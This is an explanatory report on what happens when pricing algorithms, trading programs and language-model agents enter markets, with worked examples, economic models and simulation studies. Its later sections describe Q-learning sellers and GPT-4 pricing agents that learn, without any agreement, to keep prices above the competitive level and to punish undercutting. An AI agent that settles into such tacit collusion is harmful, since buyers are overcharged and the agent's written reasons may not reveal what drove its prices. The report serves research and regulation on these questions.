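# What happens to markets and platforms when autonomous algorithmic agents enter them

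## Background: markets, platforms and the agents that enter them

An algorithmic agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in a market or on a platform without a person approving each one. These agents trade shares, set prices in online shops and at petrol stations, bid in auctions and post on social networks. Since about 2025, some have also begun to shop and negotiate for individual users. Most of these markets and platforms developed around people. Exchanges matched brokers' orders, shop managers changed prices by hand, and members of social networks read what other members had written. Incumbents are the people, firms and older programs already active when new agents arrive. Economists, computer scientists and regulators have studied what happens to incumbents after new agents arrive, including the prices they pay or receive, what it costs them to trade, whether they stay,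 and how the rules around them change.

### Three kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow fixed rules written in advance by a person. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) defines a pricing algorithm as a mapping from a competitor's price to one's own, and many repricers (software that changes a seller's prices automatically) do little more than apply such a mapping. A repricer may match the lowest rival price, undercut it by a set amount, or return to a high price once undercutting has pushed prices too low. In the experiment behind *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants designed such rules for a market with one rival. The instructions warned them that constant undercutting could start a race to the bottom, and offered a ready-made alternative, which was to start at a price of 10 and then always match the other player.

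A learning algorithm works out its own rule from results. Its owner supplies a goal, usually profit, and the program tries different prices and comes to favour those that have earned the most. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explains that the difficulty is deciding when to use a price already known to earn well and when to spend money testing others. Rivals' reactions affect the results, so the same program can end up behaving differently depending on its rivals.

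Language-model agents make decisions using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can follow instructions in ordinary language. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe AI agents as systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of people, and that can search, negotiate and buy directly. Unlike a repricer, which does one job, a language-model agent can both compare flights and answer a supplier, and its owner may never have specified how to do either.

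These kinds overlap, since a firm can use machine learning, or an employee, to revise a fixed rule every few weeks. More sophisticated agents do not necessarily have larger effects. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-machine social systems* that even simple programs can produce outcomes nobody intended when many of them depend on one another.

### How much of the web is automated

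No one counts algorithmic agents across the whole web, but companies that carry or protect web traffic count requests on their own networks, and their figures differ. Cloudflare, whose services millions of websites use, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026 (Osmonbekov, *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, 2026). Fastly, another network company, attributed 49% of all requests on its network to bots in January 2026 (King and Griffeth, *Nearly Half the Web Isn’t Human*).

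Much of this traffic comes from crawlers, which read pages for search engines or for training AI models and do not buy, sell or post anything. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that agents that browse and act on a user's behalf made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, based on data from about 1,200 customers of the security firm Human Security. Traffic from these agents grew 7,851% in a year from a very low base, according to Human Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). Request counts also overstate the number of actors. A specialist quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* noted that a single question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches. The headline percentages are therefore a poor measure of the adoption share, the fraction of participants in a given market or on a given platform that use agents.

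### Equilibrium, and what a faster seller does to it

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no participant gains by changing only their own conduct. Suppose two sellers, A and B, each offer a downloadable greeting card, and an extra copy costs nothing to supply. Each seller's weekly sales are:

copies sold = 60 − 10 × own price + 8 × rival's price

If both charge $5, each sells 50 copies and takes $250. If A alone goes up to $6, it sells 40 copies and takes $240. If A goes down to $4 it sells 60, which also brings in $240. B faces the same sums, so $5 is the equilibrium. (For any rival's price r, the most profitable reply is 3 + 0.4r, and $5 is the only price that is the best reply to itself.)

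Both sellers would be better off charging more. At $15 each would sell 30 copies and take $450, the most they can earn when they charge the same price. But A could then drop to $9, sell 90 copies and take $810, and B could do the same. This incentive to undercut tends to push the price back towards $5. Economists call a price supracompetitive if it is above the level that independent competition would produce, which here means anything over $5. That level is the equilibrium price, which need not equal cost. In the textbook case of identical sellers with identical goods the two are equal, but A's and B's cards differ enough for each seller to charge more than cost.

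Now a third seller, C, arrives. Its repricer holds its price at the average of A's and B's and reacts within seconds, while A and B change their prices once a week. To isolate the effect of speed, suppose C brings its own customers, so that each seller's sales follow the same formula with the average of the two rivals' prices in place of the single rival's price. If C were as slow as the others and simply chose its best price each week, the equilibrium would stay at $5. With the fast repricer, A's weekly takings change:

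| A's price | Two sellers, B at $5 | Fast C present, B at $5 | Fast C present, B at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $240 | $232 | $256 |
| $5 | $250 | $250 | $280 |
| $6 | $240 | $252 | $288 |
| $7 | $210 | $238 | $280 |

When A cuts its price, C immediately cuts its own, so A wins fewer customers than before. When A raises its price, C does too, so A loses fewer. The same is true for B. Both firms now gain less from cutting prices and lose less from raising them, and the new equilibrium price is $6. Buyers pay a dollar more, although nobody has agreed to anything and A and B are each only choosing their best price for the week.

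C's part in this depends on C leaving its repricer alone. With everyone at $6, C could take $290 instead of $288 by dropping to $5 until the others reacted. *Pricing with algorithms* describes this restraint as temporary commitment, because a seller's chosen algorithm sets the price until the seller next revises the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) formally model a firm with both speed and commitment and find that it can raise prices substantially on its own, even against several rivals.

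The fast seller can even look like the aggressive competitor while charging more than the competitive price. In an example from Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, the competitive price is $15 and a fast retailer always undercuts its slower rival by $3. The rival knows it can't gain by cutting its price, so it charges $20 and the fast retailer charges $17.

The pricing rule matters as much as the speed. If C had kept its price at $2 whatever the others charged, A and B would have done best by charging $4.25, and every buyer would have gained. According to Brookings, economists largely agree that algorithms that respond to demand or costs can make markets more efficient. The worry is about algorithms that respond to rivals' prices.

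### Order books and feeds

On a stock exchange, participants react to one another under much stricter rules. Most large exchanges use an order book, a running list of unmatched offers to buy and sell. More than half of the world's financial markets work this way, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A trader can post a limit order, which names a price and stays on the list until it is matched, or send a market order, which accepts a price already on the list. Orders at the best price trade first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. The usual name for this arrangement is price-time priority (*State-dependent Hawkes processes and their application to limit order book modelling*, 2018).

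*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) works through an example with Microsoft shares. The highest offer to buy (the bid) is $24.062 and the lowest offer to sell (the ask) is $24.069. The gap of $0.007 is the bid-ask spread. Someone then sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The buyer gets the 1,700 shares offered at or below that price, paying what each seller asked, and the order for the remaining 300 becomes the new bid at $24.08. The lowest remaining ask is $24.09, so the spread is now one cent.

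The spread compensates traders for posting limit orders and waiting for others to accept them. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) calls posting these orders liquidity provision because it lets others trade immediately. Traders who post them bear the cost of running the business, the risk of holding shares while the price moves, and adverse selection, which is the loss they suffer when those who accept their quoted prices have more information or get it sooner. Suppose a dealer is offering shares at $24.069 when news arrives that makes them worth $24.10. If a faster trader buys before the dealer can cancel, the dealer loses 3.1 cents a share, more than four times what it would have earned by buying at the bid and selling at the ask.

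High-frequency traders, firms that trade by computer at very high speed and hold positions briefly, can be on either side of that transaction. Those that post quotes can charge a narrower spread because they can withdraw the quotes before the loss occurs, while those that trade against other people's outdated quotes give the people who posted them reason to charge a wider one. Economic reasoning alone does not settle which effect is larger.

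A social platform's feed has a queue, as an exchange does, but no prices. The platform ranks posts, often by signs of interest such as replies and shares, so a post that moves up pushes another down. A reader with ten minutes may see 30 of the thousands available. Social bots, which are automated accounts that post, reply or share, can compete for places in the feed around the clock at almost no cost, and can add to the signs of interest used to rank posts. Search results and product listings work similarly. Exchanges publish their priority rules, but platforms generally keep the details of their ranking formulas private and change them often, so it is harder for outsiders to tell why an author has lost readers.

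### Three effects of entry

An agent can change a market through its own actions, through the incumbents' response, and through the rule changes that operators then make. In the greeting-card example, C's pricing has no effect by itself, because C charges the average of A's and B's prices, which both start at $5. The price rises only because A and B revise their prices once they know how C will react. If the platform then limited each seller to one price change a week, and A and B looked no further than the week ahead, the price would gradually return to $5.

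The response of people already in the market can also outweigh anything the agent gains. Online auctions attracted sniping programs, which bid in the last moments before closing. Studies reviewed by Tsvetkova and colleagues found that these programs save their owners little or no money, and that newcomers they outbid become less likely to enter another auction. Sometimes people copy the agent instead. On one cryptocurrency marketplace, traders followed a bot's purchases with larger purchases of their own.

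Operators usually change their rules later, and the changes need not favour the incumbents or the public. Brown and MacKay note that platforms can decide how often sellers may update their prices. A platform that prioritises sellers' profits has a reason to let some sellers update faster than others, since that softens competition without any coordination. Website owners, by contrast, have tried to restrict AI crawlers. Cloudflare (2025) surveyed robots.txt files, where owners list what crawlers may visit, and found that AI crawlers were the programs most often fully disallowed, although the files cannot enforce these restrictions.

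### Telling an effect from a coincidence

The obvious way to measure the effects of agents is to compare a market before and after they arrive, but other things change too, and the result can depend on the dates chosen. In Cloudflare's figures for 2025, non-AI bots began the year with half of all requests for web pages, seven percentage points ahead of people. Their lead was 25 points in early June, but on 2 December people led by 47% to 44%. A comparison starting in January would therefore show opposite trends depending on whether it ended in June or December.

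A second problem arises when participants choose whether to adopt an algorithm. If petrol stations buy pricing software when they expect their margins to change, their prices may move afterwards even if the software has no effect.

Difference-in-differences deals with the first problem by comparing the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. If petrol rises by 8 cents a litre in towns where stations adopt pricing software and by 5 cents in towns where none do, the estimated effect of the software is 3 cents a litre. The estimate is valid only if prices in both groups of towns would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually check whether prices moved in parallel in the years before the software was adopted.

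The assumption is easier to accept in a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some participants and not others. Brown and MacKay cite one in which a legal settlement left a petrol retailer unable to observe and react to rivals' prices quickly. The retailer slowed down because of the settlement, not because it foresaw a change in the market, so a change in prices afterwards is better evidence of how speed affects prices.

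An instrumental variable is a substitute for such an event. It makes adoption more likely and affects the outcome only through adoption. A head office's decision to offer software to all its stations might serve, if it is unrelated to conditions in any one town. If the offer raises adoption by 40 percentage points and average prices by 2 cents, the implied effect at the stations that adopted because of it is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 cents. The estimate fails if the head office changed something else at the same time, such as its fuel supplier.

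All of these methods need a comparison group that the agents have not affected, which can be hard to find in a market. Seller C's repricer raised all three sellers' prices by a dollar, to $6. A researcher who compared C with A and B, which have no repricer, would find no difference and might conclude that repricers have no effect on prices. Statisticians call this effect on the comparison group interference, and the usual remedy is to compare whole markets instead of sellers within a single market.

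## Theory: what economic models say entry should do

Economists often predict how algorithmic agents will affect a market before measuring the effect. They describe a simplified market, specify what each participant knows and wants, and solve for the equilibrium with and without the agents. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, so a model is most useful when it rules out something that researchers can then look for. The models of fast trading are the most specific.

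### Sniping and the spread

Sniping means trading against a quote before its owner can update it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that sniping results from how exchanges process orders. Their model has one security and a public signal of its value, which everyone sees at the same time. Investors arrive at random to buy or sell one unit and have no special information. N equally fast trading firms are always present, and they are indifferent to risk and can hold shares at no cost. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, calls these purposefully strong assumptions. With no private information and no holding costs, competition should drive the bid-ask spread to zero.

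When an exchange handles messages one at a time, a firm can be caught with an outdated quote even if every firm has the same news and the same equipment. Suppose one of N firms posts quotes. When news changes the asset's value, that firm sends a cancellation, and the other N − 1 firms act as snipers, sending orders to trade at the old price. The messages arrive in random order, so the cancellation comes first only one time in N. With ten firms, a sniper trades at the old price nine times out of ten.

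Let h be half the spread, which is what each investor pays for trading immediately. Suppose I investors arrive each minute, along with K jumps, each of size J. Per minute, a firm can expect to earn:

posting quotes: I × h − K × (J − h) × (N − 1)/N

sniping: K × (J − h) × 1/N

Firms will switch to whichever pays better until the two are equal, which gives:

I × h = K × (J − h)

The result does not depend on N, the number of firms. An extra firm makes snipers more likely to catch the quote, but it also reduces what the quoting firm could have earned as a sniper, and these two effects cancel.

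With four investors and one 10-cent price jump a minute, half the spread, h, satisfies 4h = 10 − h, so h is 2 cents and the spread is 4 cents. Investors pay 8 cents a minute in total. Before equipment costs, two firms would earn 4 cents a minute each, and eight would earn 1 cent each. If fast equipment costs each firm 1 cent a minute, firms enter until there are eight, when profits are zero and all 8 cents goes on equipment. If it costs 2 cents, only four firms enter, and the spread is still 4 cents.

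Making every firm faster doesn't change the spread, but each firm still has to keep up with its rivals. Budish's example is Spread Networks, which in 2010 invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made it obsolete. At a half-spread of 2 cents, a human dealer who is always too slow to cancel in time loses 8 cents a minute to snipers and only breaks even overall, so the dealer can't win business back by charging less.

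It would count against this model if spreads narrowed as a third, fourth and fifth fast firm began trading a stock while news and investors kept arriving at the same rate. A wider spread when the second firm arrives would fit the model, since a lone fast firm can't be sniped. Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, reads the model this way, though a lone firm might also use its position to charge more. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges hold an auction about every tenth of a second, which would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless. If spreads stayed the same under such auctions, that would also count against the model, because sniping would probably not be what keeps them wide.

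### Why more fast traders might widen it

Menkveld and Zoican (2017), in *Need for Speed?*, keep the race between cancelling and sniping but assume that fast traders dislike risk. A loss counts γ times as much as a gain of the same size. There are H fast traders, and each chooses whether to post quotes or to snipe as a "bandit". The exchange takes a moment to process each message. If that delay is set to zero, their condition for the two roles to be equally attractive reduces to:

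I × h = K × (J − h) × [1 + γ(H − 1)]/H

When γ is 1, the last term equals 1 and the spread is the same as before. When losses count double, the spread grows with the number of fast traders:

| Fast traders | Spread if losses and gains count equally | Spread if losses count double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 4 | 4.0 cents | 6.1 cents |
| 8 | 4.0 cents | 6.4 cents |

Each new trader still raises the risk of posting quotes and lowers the reward for sniping by the same dollar amount. But the quoting firm now puts more weight on its extra losses than on the sniping profits it gives up, so it needs a wider spread. The early entrants cause most of the widening, and with these numbers the spread never exceeds 6.7 cents.

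Menkveld and Zoican focus on the speed of the exchange itself. On a faster exchange, a market maker's quotes meet bandits (fast traders who pick off outdated quotes) more often, which widens the spread. But the market maker can also update those quotes sooner, which reduces its risk. The net effect depends on how often news arrives compared with ordinary investors, and on how much the traders dislike risk.

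Spreads that held steady or fell as more fast traders entered an otherwise unchanged market would count against this model. Brogaard and Garriott, in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, point out that neither theory allows spreads to narrow as the number of fast traders grows. They tested this on Canadian data, Breckenfelder tested it on Swedish data, and the two studies found opposite results.

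### Entrants that compete on quantity

In both models, firms compete by quoting a better price, and two firms are enough to remove any excess profit from quoting, so later entrants have none left to compete away. In the textbook alternative, which goes back to the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, each firm decides how much to supply and the price adjusts until buyers take it all.

Suppose dealers lose 2 cents a share to adverse selection, and investors trade nothing at a half-spread of 8 cents but steadily more as it falls. The equilibrium half-spread with N dealers is then 2 + 6/(N + 1) cents, which is 5 cents with one dealer, 4 with two and 3 with five. Each dealer keeps the spread wide by offering fewer shares than it could. As more dealers enter, each has a smaller share of the market and less influence on the spread.

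Boco, Germain and Rousseau (2017), in *High Frequency Trading Strategic Competition between Slow and Fast Traders*, also find that fast traders improve liquidity, using a model in which traders choose the size of their orders. The fast traders in this model are informed traders, not dealers, and they react to information sooner than other informed traders do.

Narrower spreads may come with less research into companies. According to Baldauf and Mollner's *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, faster markets have smaller spreads because traders differ less in what they know. But people who research a company have less time to trade on their findings before high-frequency traders react, so they produce less information.

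Researchers can test the quantity view by dividing the spread into the part that dealers lose to traders with better timing and the part they keep. The part they keep should shrink as firms enter. If it doesn't, the model is wrong, even if spreads fall because there is less news.

### How a quick reaction protects a high price

Unlike dealers, who are tempted to hold back supply, sellers of goods are tempted to undercut each other. The greeting-card sellers described earlier each make $250 a week at the equilibrium price of $5 and $450 at $15. But if one seller cuts its price from $15 to $9 while the others stay at $15, it makes $810.

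They can keep the price at $15 if each follows a simple strategy, which is to charge $15 as long as the other does and to charge $5 for good after any cut. The threat is believable because $5 is the equilibrium price. Call the takings from cooperating C, from undercutting D and from the punishment price P. A round is the time a rival needs to notice a cut and respond, and d is the probability that the market survives another round. Undercutting earns D once and P in every later round, so cooperation pays if:

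C/(1 − d) ≥ D + d × P/(1 − d)

which rearranges to:

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

For the card sellers this is 360/560, or about 0.64. Suppose there is a 10% chance each week that people stop buying these cards. Then d is 0.9 if rivals react after one week, but 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 0.43, if they take eight weeks. A seller's expected total takings are:

| Rival reacts after | Keep charging $15 | Undercut |
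|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | $4,500 | $5,689 |
| 4 weeks | $4,500 | $4,426 |
| 1 week | $4,500 | $3,060 |

The sellers can't sustain the high price if they review prices every two months, and can barely sustain it if they review them monthly. With repricers that respond within an hour, undercutting brings in only about $2,500. Only the reaction speed differs between these cases. To sustain the high price, the sellers must also be able to see each other's prices, and no outsider can be able to enter and undercut them both.

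This mechanism differs from the one in Brown and MacKay's model, where a fast seller raises prices without any threat of punishment. It is also harder to refute, because charging $5 forever remains an equilibrium however fast the sellers are, and so do many paths with prices in between. Low prices in a fast market are therefore consistent with it. The condition implies that a high price can last, but it doesn't explain how two sellers, or two learning programs, would arrive at that price. A better test is to force one seller to cut its price and watch how the other responds. If high prices persist although nobody punishes a cut, or although rivals react too slowly for punishment to matter, something other than the threat of punishment must be keeping them high.

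### Agents that shop

An agent that compares more offers than a person has time for would seem to make sellers compete harder. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things such an agent might do, which are to make each check of a firm easier or to do more checks before the purchase. In the paper's model, consumers arrive one after another and spend effort putting firms through a series of pass-or-fail checks. A consumer looking for a caterer, for example, might check the menu and then whether the date is available. Later consumers see the results and decide which firms are worth checking.

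A good firm can disappear through bad luck. In one example, each firm suits half of all consumers, but consumers start with no idea of that share. Even those most willing to check a firm stop once their estimate of the share falls to a third, which happens if the first check fails. Including later runs of bad luck, there is a 62% chance that consumers eventually all stop checking a given firm. If checking is free, no firm disappears. Lucier and colleagues prove that, at fixed prices, lowering the cost of checking never leaves consumers worse off in the long run.

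More thorough checking benefits consumers less reliably. If the platform records only that a caterer failed, later consumers can't tell whether the problem was the menu or the date, and may give up on a firm that would suit them. In simulations with 15 firms, 5,000 consumers and five checks before each purchase, an average of 13.3 firms survived when the platform recorded every check, and 6.7 when it recorded only the overall result. Consumers still gained on average from extra checks in both versions, so the checks can do harm but usually don't.

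More thorough checks can also leave consumers worse off by raising prices. In one example, two sellers each offer a product worth between $1 and $1.10 to anyone it suits. After a basic check, almost every consumer can choose either seller, so competition pushes prices close to zero and consumers gain about 39 cents each on average. A more thorough check rules out each seller half the time. Fewer people buy something unsuitable, and the total gain to buyers and sellers rises from 39 cents to 59 cents per consumer. But often only one seller passes and can charge more, so consumers' average gain falls to about 22 cents.

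The result on cheaper checks would be wrong if making the same checks cheaper drove out more firms in the long run, with prices fixed and feedback honest. The warning about thorough checks is only about what can happen, so a single market without the effect would not refute it. Its mechanism can still be tested, because sellers that pass stricter checks should face fewer rivals and charge more.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) compares an AI assistant that recommends two products with an AI agent that picks one for the shopper to approve. In the model, three firms sell products A, B and C, which are of high, middle and low quality. A platform carries two of them, and the AI can also find the third elsewhere. The AI knows each shopper's preferences perfectly. When shoppers compare two products themselves, they give too much weight to the attribute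 that differs more in percentage terms, which in equilibrium is price.

Suppose products A, B and C have 10, 7 and 1 points of quality. Each point is worth $5 to a shopper, who gives quality only half its proper weight when comparing products. (The prices here are illustrative, not equilibrium prices.) With A at $20 and C at $1, the shopper sees A as worth $25 and buys it, for a true gain of $50 − $20 = $30. An assistant then recommends A, now $18, and B, at $9. An agent choosing for the shopper would pick A, for a true gain of $32. But the shopper sees B as worth $17.50, which makes it look like the better deal by $1.50, and buys it for a true gain of $26. The shopper ends up $4 worse off than before, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and A became cheaper.

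Sellers also change their prices in response to the AI. An assistant shows seller B beside seller A to shoppers who care about quality, and beside seller C to those who care less. B charges everyone the same price, so cutting it to win customers from C also reduces what B earns from its other customers. B may instead give up on C's customers and charge more, which lets A charge more too.

An agent can also raise prices by correcting shoppers' excessive attention to price. In one example, shoppers' valuations are spread evenly from zero to $10 a point, quality still gets half weight without AI, and the platform carries A and B. The model's formulas give prices of $9.09 and $3.18 without AI, and $18.04 and $6.09 with an agent. If shoppers had weighed quality properly without AI, the prices would have been $18.18 and $6.36. Weighing quality properly therefore doubles the prices A and B could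 charge, while competition from C takes less than 30 cents off either one. Consumers as a group are worse off with the agent.

Guo and colleagues find that when a platform carries A and C, an assistant lowers both prices in every equilibrium they identify. Evidence that an assistant raised either price on such a platform would contradict the model, as would evidence that shoppers comparing two products do not overweight the attribute on which the products differ most.

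### Why the sign stays open

Several of these effects can operate at once. In the quantity example, going from two dealers to five cut the half-spread from 4 cents to 3, assuming adverse selection still cost 2 cents a share. If the newcomers also snipe, that cost rises. If it reaches 3.2 cents, the half-spread is back at 4 cents, and above that investors pay more than before. Theory predicts both effects but not their sizes, which depend on how often news arrives, how traders regard losses and how many of the entrants post quotes.

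The answer can also depend on what the market looked like before the agent entered. In Guo and colleagues' model, prices with an agent are the same whichever two products the platform carries, because the agent considers all three. With the numbers above, A's price ends up at $18.04. On a platform that carried A and B, that is an increase from $9.09. On one that carried A and C, which compete less closely, A's price started at $23.08, so the agent lowers it by about $5.

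## Simulations: learning algorithms and language models in artificial markets

When sellers react quickly to one another, theory allows many equilibria and doesn't predict which one a learning algorithm will reach, so researchers use simulations to find out. They build an artificial market, let algorithms act in it as sellers, buyers or workers, and run it many times while changing one feature at a time. If the algorithms are simple, researchers can also work out what each one would have done in situations that never arose. Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in real markets, because the researchers chose the algorithms, the customers and the number of rivals.

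### How Q-learning sets a price

Most simulations of pricing software use Q-learning, a method from 1989. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. A state is what the seller can observe before setting its price, usually the prices everyone charged in the previous period. An action is a price the seller could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. The seller usually picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row, and otherwise explores by picking a price at random.

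After each period the program revises the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (profit this period + d × best value in the new state)

The learning rate, a, controls how much one result can change the estimate. The discount factor, d, makes later profit count for less and has the same role as the survival probability in the condition for collusion.

Suppose greeting-card seller A uses Q-learning with a = 0.15 and d = 0.95. Both sellers charged $5 last week. This week A tries $6, B stays at $5, and A earns $240. If the cell for $6 held $4,900 and the highest value in A's new row is $5,000, this week's result implies a value of 240 + 0.95 × 5,000, or $4,990. The program raises the cell 15% of the way there, to $4,913.50, without being told how customers respond to prices or what its rival wants.

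### Two programs and a high price

Q-learning sellers had produced high prices before 2020, but researchers had mostly studied the prices, not the strategies behind them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) examined both, and many later studies have built on its experiment.

Their market had two identical sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was about 1.93. Each seller chose from 15 prices over a slightly wider range and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Its table therefore had 3,375 cells, one for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 states. With the main settings, the sellers began by choosing entirely at random, and after a million periods they did so less than 2% of the time. Calvano and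 colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and treated a pair as settled once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

They measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. For the card sellers, who make $250 a week at the competitive price and $450 at the monopoly price, a gain of 85% would mean $420 a week.

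The simulated sellers' gain was 85% with the main settings, and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a replication in a different programming language, confirmed that range. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It also fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, which is expected if the high prices depend on sellers giving weight to future profit.

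High prices could still result from poor learning, so once each pair of programs had settled on its strategies, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Both programs then followed the strategies they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically dropped its price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting and then return to high prices, which is what economists usually mean by collusion.

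### A million periods

With mid-range settings, the pairs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. In the German fuel market, where prices change about once an hour, that would be 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer type of algorithm, based on neural networks, in which each result also changes the estimates for similar prices. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. But the punishment the algorithms learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the tests.

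Firms could save time by training their programs in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of that training would carry over by pairing programs trained in different sessions. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the first round of learning took. Training in advance would therefore shorten the process but would not let separately trained programs collude immediately.

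*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) adds that the sellers in these experiments use the same algorithm with the same settings, choose from the same prices and start at the same moment. They also keep using Q-learning even though the first alternative rule the paper considers earns more. The paper argues that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate all this. Two firms might buy the same program from one supplier without an agreement, but that wouldn't explain why they kept it when another rule earned more. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

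### Prices that nobody tries

A program can also get stuck at a high price because it has stopped exploring. Suppose the two card sellers' programs have no memory of past prices and consider only this week's takings. Early on, A tries $9 in a week when B charges $5. A takes only $90, so its estimate for $9 is low. Later both sellers end up at $15 and take $450 each. Charging $9 would now bring A $810, but its estimate for that price is still about $90 and it no longer experiments. The price therefore stays at $15, even though neither seller would punish a cut.

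Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, call this spurious collusion, because it can appear in markets where real collusion is impossible. More exploration or a better update rule can prevent it. If A used its knowledge of the market each week to work out what $9 would have earned, it would soon correct the estimate. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted sellers who learn this way end up charging the competitive price.

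Prices also depend on whether sellers take their rivals' prices into account. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied this with sellers that estimate demand from past sales. When two sellers ignored each other's prices and gradually stopped experimenting, one run ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and a third in between. Sellers that tracked their rivals earned more than those that didn't, which gives every seller a reason to track, and when all of them do, prices become competitive. High prices that arise because sellers ignore their rivals are therefore less likely to last. The result doesn't apply to high prices sustained by the threat of a price war, because these sellers only try to maximise revenue in the next period and so couldn't use such threats.

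Out-of-date information about rivals does not reliably bring prices down. In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) simulated 960 markets with Q-learning sellers, varying how old this information was and how often sellers could change prices. On average, buyers did worse than under competitive pricing in all 16 sets of conditions.

### Does the threat hold the price up?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the forced price cut on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers and got the same pattern. Then they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other seller dropped its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it would after a cut, and prices then recovered. This makes the drop after a cut weaker evidence that the programs have learned to deter undercutting. It doesn't rule out a punishment strategy,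 because such a strategy can respond to any departure from the usual price.

Once learning stops, the two sellers' tables determine what follows any pair of prices. For 914 of the 1,024 pairs of tables, all 225 possible price pairs led to the same long-run outcome, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the sellers could restart cooperation after any disruption.

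The two studies differ most on whether undercutting the high price is profitable. Cutting the price for one period lost money in 92% of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, close to the original result. They then calculated the best long-run plan for each seller, given exactly how its partner would react. This plan raised profits by 17.5% on average, and at least one seller could gain in all but one pair. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high price survives because neither seller tries the more profitable plans.

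Other evidence points towards punishment. Calvano and colleagues found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further, which they argue would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, mapped where every state led for 1,800 pairs of sellers. The more profitable the pair, the more its routes back to the long-run price tended to pass through a single bottleneck, as they would if the sellers went through a punishment phase. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (October 2026), a separate audit from the same month as the critical one, reported that Q-learning sellers learn to punish in this market, but Q-learning agents in a trading game don't.

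The two sides partly mean different things by enforcement. The learned response usually makes a brief price cut unprofitable, which is enough to call it a punishment, but it often fails against a rival that plans several moves ahead. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that even a clever opponent could gain very little from their sellers, but newer calculations contradict that. High prices between two Q-learning programs may therefore fall when a more capable competitor enters the market.

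Buyers are overcharged the same amount either way, but the remedy may differ. If the high price depends on two particular programs having learned together, replacing one lowers it, at least until the new pair adapts. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) warns that regulators may struggle to tell sellers who price naively from those manipulating the market, and argues that they need to regulate both.

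### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put language models into the same kind of market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each was told to maximise long-run profit and was given a record of recent prices and results, along with short notes it had written in earlier periods. The agents couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination, but they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

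These agents needed a few dozen periods rather than hundreds of thousands, so the objection about slow learning mostly doesn't apply to them. Their notes often included concerns about price wars, which suggests a motive, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its decision.

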